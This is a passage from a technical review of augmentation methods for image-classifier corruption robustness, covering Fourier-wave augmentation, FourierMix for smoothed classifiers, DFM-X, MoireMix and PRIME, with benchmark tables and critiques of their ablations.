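Vaish and colleagues call the images with added waves adversarial, although their program never searches for a wave that raises the loss. They took the two-path design from AugMax, a 2021 method that does use gradients to search for the hardest mixture of ordinary operations. To justify the term, they made 100 altered copies of each of three photographs and plotted the features that an ordinary ResNet-50 computed for them. The features of the copies with waves were scattered much like those of copies made by a gradient attack, and unlike those of copies made by ordinary augmentations. "Adversarial" here means unnatural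 and hard for the network, not necessarily the worst case.

AugMax's search seems unnecessary for corruption robustness. With AugMix on the main path and the same consistency loss, a ResNet-18 reached 36.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C with AFA and 36.5% with AugMax. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMax was slightly ahead, with 90.4% against 90.0%.

The table shows ResNet-50 accuracy in percent, without and with AFA. PRIME composes random filters, warps and color maps.

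| Main augmentation | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 → 76.5 | 39.2 → 46.2 | 39.9 → 47.6 |
| APR, both forms | 71.9 → 74.4 | 42.9 → 47.6 | 45.9 → 51.4 |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 74.7 → 75.6 | 43.4 → 50.6 | 44.6 → 51.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 75.9 → 76.6 | 43.4 → 50.3 | 41.8 → 49.7 |
| PRIME | 72.1 → 74.5 | 49.2 → 53.9 | 46.4 → 54.2 |

Clean accuracy rises in every row of the table. In a separate test with the smaller ResNet-18 and standard augmentation, it fell from 68.9% to 68.2%, and ImageNet-C accuracy rose by only three points. On CIFAR-10-C, AFA alone raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 73.7% to 88.2%, but adding it to PRIME raised accuracy only from 89.8% to 90.6%.

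Some of the ImageNet gains probably come from extra computation. AFA processes two versions of each image, which takes twice the computation of standard training and 1.62 times the memory, while AugMax takes eight times the computation. Vaish and colleagues trained all their ResNets on ImageNet from scratch for 90 epochs, and several baselines are weak. Their AugMix network reached 43.4% on ImageNet-C, while Rusak and colleagues measured 48.3% for AugMix. In a comparison by Vaish and colleagues, an AugMix network trained for 180 epochs did better than AugMix plus AFA on most individual corruptions.

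Their ablation also doesn't show how much the separate normalization layers help. A ResNet-18 trained in a single path with waves on all images reached 83.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 92.4% on clean images, compared with 88.2% and 94.7% for the two-path version. But the two-path network also trained on images without waves, which could explain much of the difference, since half-clean batches had already helped with Gaussian noise. A compact transformer without batch normalization gained eight points on ImageNet-C, one more than ResNet-50, so separate normalization can't be essential.

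### FourierMix and smoothed classifiers

Low-frequency weakness is a particular problem for smoothed classifiers, which need Gaussian noise to work. A smoothed classifier adds noise to many copies of an image and returns the most frequent prediction. If the top class has probability $p_A$ under this noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, no change to the image with a norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

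can alter the prediction. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, this certified radius is 0.32. The underlying network has to recognize noisy images, so it normally trains on them.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured the average certified radius on corrupted images, counting misclassified images as zero. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with Gaussian noise, it fell from 0.461 on clean images to 0.187 on images corrupted with fog and 0.137 on those with contrast corruption. The published version, *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, adds that a certification method based on interval bounds has the same weakness.

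Their remedy, FourierMix, changes every frequency in proportion to its strength in the photograph:

$$A'(u,v) = A(u,v)\,a_{u,v}, \qquad P'(u,v) = P(u,v) + p_{u,v}.$$

Here $A$ and $P$ are the amplitude and phase, $a_{u,v}$ is uniform between $1-s_A$ and $1+s_A$, and $p_{u,v}$ comes from a Gaussian cut off at $\pm s_P$. The amplitude limit $s_A$ ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. The phase limit $s_P$ ranges from 15 to 45 degrees for CIFAR and from 45 to 135 degrees for ImageNet, because larger images tolerate more phase change. The program blends the result with a geometrically transformed copy, combines three such blends with random weights, and mixes in the original. A two-level consistency loss compares predictions between noisy copies of one version and between different versions of the same photograph.

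The table gives average certified radii for CIFAR-10. The low-frequency group contains brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast.

| Training, always with Gaussian noise | Clean | Low | Middle | High | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.435 | 0.363 |
| Ordinary consistency loss | 0.535 | 0.346 | 0.451 | 0.520 | 0.439 |
| AugMix, two-level loss | 0.520 | 0.369 | 0.444 | 0.497 | 0.437 |
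| FourierMix, two-level loss | 0.535 | 0.384 | 0.473 | 0.521 | 0.460 |

FourierMix has the largest radius in every column except clean, where it ties for the largest. However, a consistency loss between noisy copies, without the Fourier changes, gives 0.076 of the total 0.097 gain over plain noise. The Fourier changes matter more for low frequencies, where they account for nearly half the gain. On ImageNet-C, the ordinary consistency loss and the best FourierMix network were nearly equal, at 0.395 and 0.399.

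Sun and colleagues also built CIFAR-10-F, a benchmark of noise centered on 16 frequencies with varying spread. FourierMix beat AugMix on it by 11.8% on average when both used the two-level loss.

### Frequency shortcuts and DFM-X

A program can target the frequencies a network depends on too heavily instead of covering the whole spectrum. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognize a class, even when little of the object remains visible. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), a ResNet-18 recognized 90% of zebras when the images kept only the 10% of frequencies most important for that class. It also labeled 12% of non-zebra images as zebras.

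*DFM-X* (Wang, Brune and colleagues, 2023) makes training images using sets of frequencies that matter for recognizing each class. To find a class's set, an algorithm removes one frequency at a time from the images. It restores the frequency if the loss rises above a threshold and otherwise leaves it out for the remaining steps. The frequencies that remain form a mask called a dominant frequency map. During training, the program filters a chosen percentage of images with the mask of a different class and keeps their original labels. An image of a truck may then contain only the frequencies that mattered for recognizing birds, so those frequencies no longer indicate a bird.

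With half of the images filtered, a ResNet-18's average accuracy on 19 CIFAR-10 corruptions rose from 77.5% to 81.4%, and its clean accuracy stayed at 92.1%. AugMix alone reached 83.5%, and adding the filtered images raised this to 84.6%. But the mCE rose slightly, from 76.4 to 77.3, because only noise improved:

| ResNet-18 training, corruption error | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
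| AugMix | 62.0 | 86.2 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| AugMix and DFM-X | 50.8 | 91.0 | 79.6 | 82.6 |

The combination worked better on a ResNet-34, where the mCE fell from 79.7 to 65.8, although AugMix alone did unusually badly on that network. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the use of more frequencies. They did not train a network with random masks of the same size, so it is unclear whether the choice of frequencies matters. As they describe it, the algorithm also computes masks from the test images, so a little information about the test set leaks into training.

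*Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that ResNet-18 networks trained with AugMix or style augmentation used more frequency shortcuts than one trained normally. Changing only the low frequencies of training images also increased shortcut use, possibly because the network found new shortcuts at high frequencies.

### MoireMix

Matsuo, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026), in *MoireMix*, add rings instead of straight stripes. Their method builds on PixMix, which mixes photographs with fractals or other artificial pictures from a stored collection. MoireMix computes its pictures during training, from a few random centers $c_i$ and frequencies $f_i$ between 1 and 100:

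$$M(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sin\!\left(2\pi f_i\,\frac{\lVert p - c_i\rVert}{W}\right),$$

where $p$ is a pixel position and $W$ the image width. Overlapping rings produce the fringes known as moiré patterns. The program rescales the pattern to the valid range and copies it to all three color channels. It then runs up to four rounds of mixing, each of which adds or multiplies in either the pattern or an augmented copy of the photograph.

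Adding chosen frequencies to training images raised the accuracy of the vision transformer ViT-Base on ImageNet-C from 34.4% to 50.5%, and its accuracy on clean images from 69.2% to 73.1%. Mixup reached 45.1% on ImageNet-C and 74.1% on clean images. PixMix, which uses stored pictures, reached 53.7% and 75.6%.

Matsuo and colleagues also put dead-leaves images and Perlin noise through the same pipeline. Dead-leaves images are made of random overlapping shapes with sharp edges, while Perlin noise is smooth, cloud-like and mostly low-frequency.

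| Pattern | Milliseconds per image | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stripe pattern | 0.9 | 73.4 | 50.4 | 23.0 |
| Moiré rings | 2.6 | 73.1 | 50.5 | 23.1 |
| AFA waves | 17.2 | 74.2 | 48.6 | 24.0 |
| Dead leaves | 5.0 | 74.4 | 53.8 | 23.5 |
| Perlin noise | 59.2 | 72.6 | 54.9 | 20.6 |

They conclude that superimposing diverse frequencies is the key to robustness, but stripes of one frequency and direction do as well as rings. The Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so overlapping rings contain no frequencies that the separate rings lack. In a smaller ablation with ViT-Tiny, single ring patterns gave 33.0% on ImageNet-C, one to three gave 32.7%, one to four gave 34.3% and one to five gave 32.6%. These differences look more like variation between runs than an effect of combining more rings. They also report no network trained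 with the mixing pipeline but without a pattern, so the pipeline itself may account for much of the 16-point gain.

### Does covering a frequency protect against corruptions there?

Training on images with added sine waves reliably protects a network against such waves, but protection against natural corruptions at the same frequencies is much less certain. The protection transfers best to noise. AFA's largest gains were on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise and on two ImageNet-C-bar corruptions that are also made of sine waves, which partly explains its high scores on that benchmark.

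Heat maps exaggerate how much protection a network gains from training on added waves. AFA made ResNet-18 less sensitive to waves, especially at middle and high frequencies, even when combined with PRIME or TrivialAugment, but one would expect this after training on nearly the same waves. Matsuo and colleagues warn of this bias. Their network trained on stripes had an almost perfect heat map and their network trained on rings had a clearly worse one, yet the two had practically the same accuracy on ImageNet-C.

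Soklaski and colleagues' network, trained on images with added waves, did worse than AugMix on impulse noise, even though the waves covered every frequency. An isolated bright pixel is a sum of equally strong waves of all frequencies whose crests meet at that point, and adding one wave at a time never produces this alignment. The loss can be avoided, since AFA improved robustness to impulse noise on ImageNet.

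The same network also lost accuracy on contrast. A contrast change weakens all the waves together, which FourierMix almost never does because it draws a separate factor for each wave. This may be why contrast remained its worst corruption, with a certified radius of 0.220, followed by fog at 0.275. Both radii had improved considerably but were still far below the clean radius of 0.535.

Networks trained with moiré patterns also do poorly on fog, as did the network trained on fog-like noise. *MoireDB* (Matsuo and colleagues, 2025) used a stored set of moiré images in the PixMix pipeline. The error on CIFAR-100 fog was 28.2%, the highest of the five image sets compared. Computer-generated fractals had an error of 22.1% on fog, but their average accuracy over all corruptions was about four points lower than that of the moiré images.

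Training with moiré patterns gives little protection even against realistic moiré. Matsuo and colleagues simulated photographs of an LCD screen, including the camera's color filter and JPEG compression. MoireMix reached 36.2% accuracy on these images, compared with 35.7% for Mixup, 44.0% for dead leaves and 45.9% for AFA waves. Color may be the reason, because a camera's color filter produces colored fringes, while MoireMix adds only gray ones. Gray stripes also scored low, at 35.9%, ten points less than AFA's waves, which differ between color channels.

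## PRIME and random compositions of filters, warps and color maps

Added waves protect a network well against noise but less reliably against fog or a loss of contrast, which change the photograph's own content. In *PRIME* (short for "primitives of maximum entropy"), Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) tried to cover a wider range of corruptions with three kinds of random change. A filter changes the waves that make up the image, a warp moves its pixels, and a color map changes their values.

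### The model of corruptions

Modas and colleagues describe a corrupted image as a weighted sum of chains of primitives:

$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, \big(g^i_1 \circ \dots \circ g^i_m\big)(x), \qquad g^i_j \in \{\omega, \tau, \gamma\}.$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, and each $g$ is a filter $\omega$, a warp $\tau$ or a color map $\gamma$. The circles mean that each transformation acts on the output of the one before it, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight of chain $i$.

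Each primitive also needs a probability distribution. The method fixes an expected strength $\sigma^2$ and a smoothness $K$, then uses the distribution with the highest entropy that satisfies these and any border conditions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds as few assumptions as possible beyond these conditions. For a single number with a given mean and variance, the highest-entropy distribution is a Gaussian. At a standard deviation of 1, a Gaussian has an entropy of 1.42, compared with 1.24 for a uniform distribution.

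This argument applies to each primitive separately, not to the chains or their sums. Modas and colleagues also didn't train a network on the same primitives drawn from other distributions, so their experiments don't show how much the maximum-entropy choice contributes.

### The three primitives

The random filter is

$$\omega(x) = x * (\delta + \omega'),$$

where $*$ is convolution, $\delta$ is the filter that leaves an image unchanged, and $\omega'$ is a $K_\omega \times K_\omega$ grid of independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\sigma_\omega$. Like the random convolutions described earlier, it multiplies each wave in the image by a complex number. That number is $1 + W'(u,v)$, where $W'$ is the Fourier transform of $\omega'$, so a weak filter changes the image only slightly.

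The filters can be strong, however, since $\sigma_\omega$ goes up to 4. At this maximum, the sum of the nine random weights in a 3-by-3 filter has a standard deviation of 12. The formula alone would push most pixels far outside the valid range, so the program presumably rescales or clips the result.

The warp takes the color of each position $r = (r_1, r_2)$ from a slightly different position:

$$\tau(x)(r) = x\big(r + \Delta(r)\big), \qquad \Delta(r) = \sum_{k,l \ge 1} b_{kl}\,\sin(k\pi r_1)\,\sin(l\pi r_2).$$

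The sum includes every pair of whole numbers for which $k^2+l^2$ is at most $K_\tau^2$. Both coordinates run from 0 to 1, so every term is zero along the edges and the border of the image stays in place. The coefficients $b_{kl}$ are Gaussian with variance $\sigma_\tau^2/(k^2+l^2)$, so a broad bend with $k=l=1$ is typically ten times as large as a ripple with $k=l=10$. Petrini and colleagues developed this warp to study how small deformations affect networks, and they worked out limits on its strength that keep the image from folding over itself.

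The color map adds sine waves to the pixel values instead of the positions:

$$\gamma(x)(r) = x(r) + \sum_{n=1}^{K_\gamma} \beta_n \sin\big(\pi n\, x(r)\big).$$

Each color channel has its own Gaussian coefficients $\beta_n$, with standard deviation $\sigma_\gamma$. The sines are zero at 0 and 1, so black and white stay fixed while the values between them shift. Unlike in the warp, the coefficients don't shrink as the frequency rises, because Modas and colleagues found that shrinking them made the color maps too smooth to notice.

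| Primitive | Smoothness $K$, ImageNet / CIFAR | Maximum strength $\sigma$, ImageNet / CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 |
| Warp | 500 / 100 | Petrini and colleagues' limits |
| Color map | 500 / 10 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

On ImageNet, each color map uses only 20 consecutive frequencies from a random part of the range, to save memory.

Modas and colleagues chose these parameters by looking at example images, aiming for the strongest distortion that left the content recognizable. When they later scaled all the strengths up and down, the original settings were close to the best for ImageNet-100 but about five times too strong for CIFAR-10.

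### From a photograph to a training image

The program makes each training image as follows:

1. Start three chains, each with a copy of the photograph.
2. For each of the three steps in a chain, choose a filter, a warp, a color map or no change, with equal probability. Draw a random strength between that primitive's minimum and maximum, and apply it.
3. Draw four random weights that add up to 1, one for each chain and one for the original photograph.
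4. Average the four images with these weights.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, so every way of dividing the weight among the four images is equally likely. Each image gets a quarter of the weight on average, and the original gets more than half in one case out of eight.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.40 in the photograph and 0.70, 0.35 and 0.10 in the three chains. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its new value is $0.16 + 0.21 + 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.45$. The general model allows any real weights, but the program's weights are never negative, so the result stays between the smallest and largest of the four values.

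PRIME has the same structure of chains and blending as AugMix. The main difference is that it replaces AugMix's list of standard image operations with the three random primitives.

### What each primitive contributes

Modas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 with every combination of primitives, without a consistency loss. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Primitives | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Clean |
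|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 88.0 |
| Filters | 64.1 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 87.3 |
| Warps | 53.8 | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 87.0 |
| Color maps | 59.9 | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 | 86.9 |
| Filters and warps | 64.5 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 66.8 | 73.9 | 87.7 |
| Filters and color maps | 67.5 | 77.2 | 55.7 | 65.3 | 74.2 | 87.1 |
| Warps and color maps | 63.3 | 74.7 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 86.2 |
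| All three | 68.8 | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 87.1 |

Combining filters, warps and color maps works best, but their benefits overlap. Their separate gains add up to 28.7 points, compared with 19.1 for the full combination. Leaving out the filters reduces the combined gain by 5.5 points, leaving out the color maps by 4.3, and leaving out the warps by only 1.3.

The paper says that filters mainly help with blur, weather and digital corruptions, but in the table their largest gain by far is on noise, at 33 points. This could be because photographs already contain some fine grain, and a filter that happens to strengthen high frequencies makes it more visible. Filters are also the only primitive that helps much with weather, while color maps don't help with it at all.

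### Protection from noise without adding noise

PRIME doesn't use additive noise. Modas and colleagues note that their model could easily include it, but they left it out because most corruption benchmarks don't allow it in training. The color maps produce a similar effect because they can turn tiny differences in brightness into visible ones.

Suppose a color map has the single frequency $n = 100$ and the coefficient 0.05, and two neighboring pixels in a patch of sky have the values 0.500 and 0.504, one step apart on the usual 256-step scale. The sine is 0 for the first pixel and 0.94 for the second, so the map changes their values to 0.500 and 0.551, which makes the difference 13 times as large. Most photographs have such small differences scattered irregularly across them, so the result looks grainy.

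The grain still differs from real noise because pixels with exactly the same color change by the same amount. A uniform area therefore stays uniform, and a smooth gradient breaks into fine bands.

At full strength, the 20 sine waves of an ImageNet color map change a typical pixel value by about 0.16, between the second and third severities of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Blending then weakens the grain this adds and restores much of the original image. If the chain with the color map gets a quarter of the weight, the change shrinks to 0.04, half the strength of the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Filters later in the chain can strengthen the grain again, which may be why filters and color maps together protect against noise better than either alone.

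The supplement to the published version of *PRIME* shows selected examples of blends that resemble other corruptions: the original plus a filtered copy looks like frost, the original plus a color-mapped copy looks like shot noise, and two differently warped copies look like glass blur. AugMix's operations can also produce such resemblances. For instance, a photograph blended with two shifted copies of itself resembles defocus blur, which fits AugMix's good results on blur.

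Modas and colleagues attribute much of PRIME's improvement on particular corruptions to blending. They did not train a network without blending, so their evidence is limited to how the images look and the distance measurements discussed below.

### Benchmark results

The next table compares ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, in percent. The group means are calculated from the results for single corruptions.

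| Training | Consistency loss | Clean | ImageNet-C | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 76.1 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 35.1 | 46.0 | 45.6 |
| AugMix | yes | 77.5 | 48.3 | 39.8 | 46.3 | 50.1 | 55.1 |
| DeepAugment | no | 76.7 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 45.0 | 54.4 | 56.0 |
| PRIME | no | 77.0 | 55.0 | 61.1 | 45.3 | 56.0 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | yes | 75.8 | 58.1 | 59.4 | 54.6 | 57.4 | 61.3 |
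| DeepAugment and PRIME | no | 75.5 | 59.9 | 67.1 | 51.3 | 59.3 | 63.8 |

The paper's main table gives 38.1% for the standard network, which is probably a misprint. The paper's results for the individual corruptions average 39.1%, close to the 39.2% that Rusak and colleagues measured.

PRIME beats DeepAugment by 2.4 points without pretrained image-to-image networks. On the 12 corruptions other than noise, it averages 53.4%, against 51.8% for DeepAugment and 50.5% for AugMix. Blur is its weak point, where AugMix is slightly better. Combining PRIME with DeepAugment gives the highest average, but excluding the noise corruptions, this combination leads DeepAugment with AugMix by only 0.4 points (58.1% against 57.7%).

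PRIME also avoids the losses on low-frequency corruptions that come with Gaussian noise training. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 54.1% on fog and from 39.0% to 58.2% on contrast. The contrast gain is less surprising because the filters can change contrast directly. By the formula, a filter whose weights add up to 2 doubles the brightness of a flat area. Modas and colleagues note that blending filtered images with the original produces changes similar to the brightness and contrast corruptions. AugMix's operations avoid this overlap.

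PRIME's advantage over DeepAugment comes from severe corruptions. At the lowest severity the two methods are nearly equal, with PRIME at 68.9% and DeepAugment at 69.0%, but at the highest severity PRIME reaches 37.6% and DeepAugment 32.1%.

The main experiments on the smaller datasets all used a ResNet-18 and trained PRIME with a consistency loss. PRIME reached 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 68.2% on CIFAR-100-C and 71.6% on corrupted ImageNet-100 images, compared with 88.6%, 64.9% and 60.7% for AugMix. Without the consistency loss, PRIME reached 68.8% on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images, only about one point above DeepAugment's 67.7%.

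*PRIME augmentations* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2022), the method's code repository, lists slightly different networks. Its figure for PRIME's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C is 89.0%, which leaves PRIME only slightly ahead of AugMix. An ImageNet network trained with the consistency loss reached 56.4% on ImageNet-C.

The supplement to *PRIME* also compares PRIME with two adversarial methods. AugMax was half a point better than PRIME on CIFAR-10-C and 2.5 points worse on CIFAR-100-C, but it trained for twice as many epochs and took about ten times as long. AdversarialAugment's mCE of 75.0 on ImageNet-C isn't directly comparable with PRIME's 57.5, because AdversarialAugment was trained on smaller images. AdversarialAugment reduced mCE by 7.4 points from its baseline, while PRIME reduced it by 19.2 points from its own, so PRIME still seems clearly better.

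### Adapting to the corruption at test time

PRIME's advantage shrinks when a network can adjust to the corruption it meets. Corruption shifts the feature statistics that batch-normalization layers store during training. Modas and colleagues replaced each stored value $z_s$ with a mixture of itself and the value $z_t$ measured on $n$ unlabeled corrupted images:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{N}{N+n}\, z_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\, z_t .$$

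With $N = 16$, eight corrupted images contribute a third of the new value. The table gives accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 images, in percent. The last column uses 400 images and none of the stored values.

| Training | No adaptation | 8 images | 400 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.7 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| AugMix | 60.7 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| DeepAugment | 67.7 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| PRIME | 71.6 | 75.3 | 76.6 |

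PRIME remains the most accurate, but its lead over AugMix falls from 10.9 to 3.6 points. A simple correction of feature statistics can therefore provide part of PRIME's benefit. However, the correction needs several images with the same corruption, while PRIME works on the first image.

### Training time and stored copies

On ImageNet-100, training with PRIME took 1.27 times as long as standard training, compared with 1.20 times for AugMix. These figures presumably exclude the consistency loss, since Vaish and colleagues reported that AugMix with this loss needs three times the computation of standard training. They also found that PRIME needs 2.5 times the memory, even without the loss.

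A program can also make the images before training and store them, as DeepAugment does. Modas and colleagues stored between one and ten PRIME versions of each training image. They shortened training in proportion to keep the number of weight updates the same.

Corruption accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 65% with one stored version, already above AugMix, and 67.2% with four. Storing more than four helped very little. Accuracy was 68.8% when the program drew new transformations throughout training. On CIFAR-10, four stored versions gave 88.8% and new transformations gave 89.3%.

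Much of the benefit thus comes from a few fixed distortions per photograph. But adding four distorted copies of each photograph makes the dataset five times as large, which is a lot of extra data to store to avoid a 27% increase in training time.

### Do PRIME's images imitate the test corruptions?

To explain why PRIME beats AugMix, Modas and colleagues measured how close each method's images come to those in ImageNet-C. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and made all 75 corrupted versions of each, as well as 100 augmented ones. They then passed all the images through SimCLRv2, a network trained without labels, and compared its features $\phi$. For a corrupted image $\hat{x}$ and the augmented versions $\tilde{x}_t$ of the same photograph, the distance is

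$$d(\hat{x}) = \min_{t} \left\{ 1 - \frac{\phi(\hat{x})^{\top}\phi(\tilde{x}_t)}{\lVert\phi(\hat{x})\rVert\,\lVert\phi(\tilde{x}_t)\rVert} \right\}.$$

It is zero if at least one of the 100 augmented images has features pointing in the same direction as those of the corrupted image. The table gives the distances in thousandths.

| Images compared with the corruptions | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
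| Clean photographs | 25.4 | 6.4 |
| AugMix without blending | 20.6 | 3.6 |
| AugMix | 17.5 | 2.6 |
| PRIME without blending | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| PRIME | 7.7 | 1.6 |

PRIME's average distance to the corruptions is less than half of AugMix's. Most of the reduction comes from the primitives, since PRIME without blending is much closer to the corruptions than AugMix with blending. Blending mainly helps with the corruptions that are hardest to match. It lowers PRIME's distance from 7.1 to 5.8 at the 75th percentile, but raises the distance slightly at the 25th, from 0.24 to 0.32.

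Modas and colleagues interpret the small distance as a sign that PRIME covers a broad space of corruptions, but it could also come from a specific resemblance to the benchmark. This test can't distinguish the two, since a program that copied the 15 test corruptions would score even better without providing any evidence about unforeseen ones. The distinction matters because *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* found that similarity between augmentations and test corruptions strongly predicts accuracy.

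The corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar are a better check because they look different from those in ImageNet-C. The table shows how many points of accuracy PRIME gains over standard training on each set, calculated from the published accuracies. CCT is a compact transformer that begins with convolutions.

| Experiment | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Modas and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 15.8 | 9.6 |
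| Vaish and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| Vaish and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 10.7 | 7.2 |
| Vaish and colleagues, CCT | 10.2 | 4.2 |

PRIME also improves accuracy on the dissimilar corruptions, so its gains don't come only from imitating the benchmark. On these corruptions, the gain shrinks by about a third for the ResNets, whose baseline accuracy is about the same on both sets, and by more than half for the transformer.

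In the experiments by Modas and colleagues, DeepAugment's gain shrinks by a similar proportion, from 13.4 to 8.3 points, so the decline isn't specific to PRIME. PRIME still leads DeepAugment on ImageNet-C-bar, by 49.6% to 48.3%, but about three-quarters of that lead comes from a single corruption, plasma noise, and the two methods are practically equal without it.

### Independent tests and later work

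The ResNet-50 that Vaish and colleagues trained with PRIME was almost six points less accurate on ImageNet-C than the original from Modas and colleagues. This may be because Vaish and colleagues started from random weights, while Modas and colleagues fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet. PRIME still led AugMix by 5.8 points, close to its original lead of 6.7.

PRIME was also the best single augmentation for the other two networks trained on ImageNet. It reached 43.6% with a ResNet-18, compared with 36.9% for TrivialAugment, and 54.1% with CCT, compared with 50.2%. On TinyImageNet-C it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 25.9% to 39.7%. On CIFAR-10-C its accuracy matched the figure reported in the original paper.

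Fourier heat maps show that a ResNet-18 trained with PRIME remained vulnerable to waves at low and middle-to-high frequencies, even though random filters aren't biased toward any frequency on average. A filter rescales waves already in the photograph, so it can't add a strong wave at a frequency where the photograph has almost none. Combining PRIME with Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation reduced this vulnerability and raised CCT's accuracy on ImageNet-C to 58.7%, the highest in the experiments by Vaish and colleagues.

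Newer work treats PRIME as established but no longer the leading method on small images. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* names NoisyMix as the top method for the corrupted CIFAR sets on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *Suppress and Diversify* describes PRIME as extending AugMix's mixing to the spatial domain, although the warps contributed least in the original PRIME ablation.

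## The cost in clean accuracy and ways to reduce it

Training on altered photographs can make a network worse at classifying unaltered ones. The table shows how the main methods changed clean accuracy. The studies used different training times and starting weights, so each network is comparable only with the standard network in its own group.

| Dataset, network and study | Training | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Change in clean |
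|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, Rusak and colleagues | Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | |
| | Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 75.9 | 49.4 | −0.2 |
| | Learned noise (ANT 3x3) | 76.1 | 50.4 | 0.0 |
| | Stylized and ordinary images | 74.6 | 45.2 | −1.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, Modas and colleagues | Standard | 76.1 | 38.1 | |
| | AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | +1.4 |
| | DeepAugment | 76.7 | 52.6 | +0.6 |
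| | PRIME | 77.0 | 55.0 | +0.9 |
| | DeepAugment and PRIME | 75.5 | 59.9 | −0.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, Vaish and colleagues | Standard | 75.6 | 39.2 | |
| | Fourier waves (AFA) | 76.5 | 46.2 | +0.9 |
| | AugMix | 74.7 | 43.4 | −0.9 |
| | Amplitude swaps (APR) | 71.9 | 42.9 | −3.7 |
| | PRIME | 72.1 | 49.2 | −3.5 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18, Modas and colleagues | Standard | 88.0 | 49.7 | |
| | AugMix | 88.7 | 60.7 | +0.7 |
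| | DeepAugment | 86.3 | 67.7 | −1.7 |
| | PRIME | 85.9 | 71.6 | −2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Modas and colleagues | Standard | 95.0 | 74.0 | |
| | AugMix | 95.2 | 88.6 | +0.2 |
| | PRIME | 94.2 | 89.8 | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, Modas and colleagues | Standard | 76.7 | 51.9 | |
| | AugMix | 78.2 | 64.9 | +1.5 |
| | PRIME | 78.4 | 68.2 | +1.7 |

Modas and colleagues list 38.1% for the standard ImageNet network, which is probably a misprint for 39.1%. Permuted AdaIN and DSU, which randomize style inside the network, raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.6 and 0.4 points, respectively.

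The same method can raise clean accuracy on one dataset and lower it on another. PRIME lowered it by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on ImageNet-100 but raised it by 1.7 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a standard network probably overfits there and benefits from extra variety. The number of images per class can't be the whole explanation, because ImageNet-100 has fewer per class than CIFAR-10, yet PRIME reduced accuracy more there.

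Part of the ImageNet-100 loss comes from the consistency loss, not from PRIME's images. Without it, PRIME lost only 0.9 points.

The training procedure can matter even more than the dataset. On the full ImageNet, PRIME raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points when Modas and colleagues fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50, but lowered it by 3.5 points when Vaish and colleagues trained one from random weights. The fine-tuned network received extra training that the standard network did not, so the 0.9-point gain includes the effect of that training.

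### PRIME at different strengths

Modas and colleagues measured the trade-off directly by multiplying all of PRIME's strengths by a factor $\alpha$ and training a new ResNet-18 for each value. They tried 100 values between 0.001 and 100 on CIFAR-10 and 20 values between 0.01 and 100 on ImageNet-100. To save computation, they trained each network for only 30 epochs and left out the consistency loss.

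Corruption accuracy peaked near $\alpha = 0.2$ on CIFAR-10 and near $\alpha = 1$ on ImageNet-100. Strengthening the distortions up to these values raised corruption accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, and strengthening them further slightly lowered both.

PRIME's CIFAR-10 result in the first table used $\alpha = 1$, so weaker distortions might have avoided some of the 0.8-point drop without reducing robustness. But that network trained for longer and with the consistency loss, and stronger distortions may work better under those conditions.

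### Why clean accuracy falls

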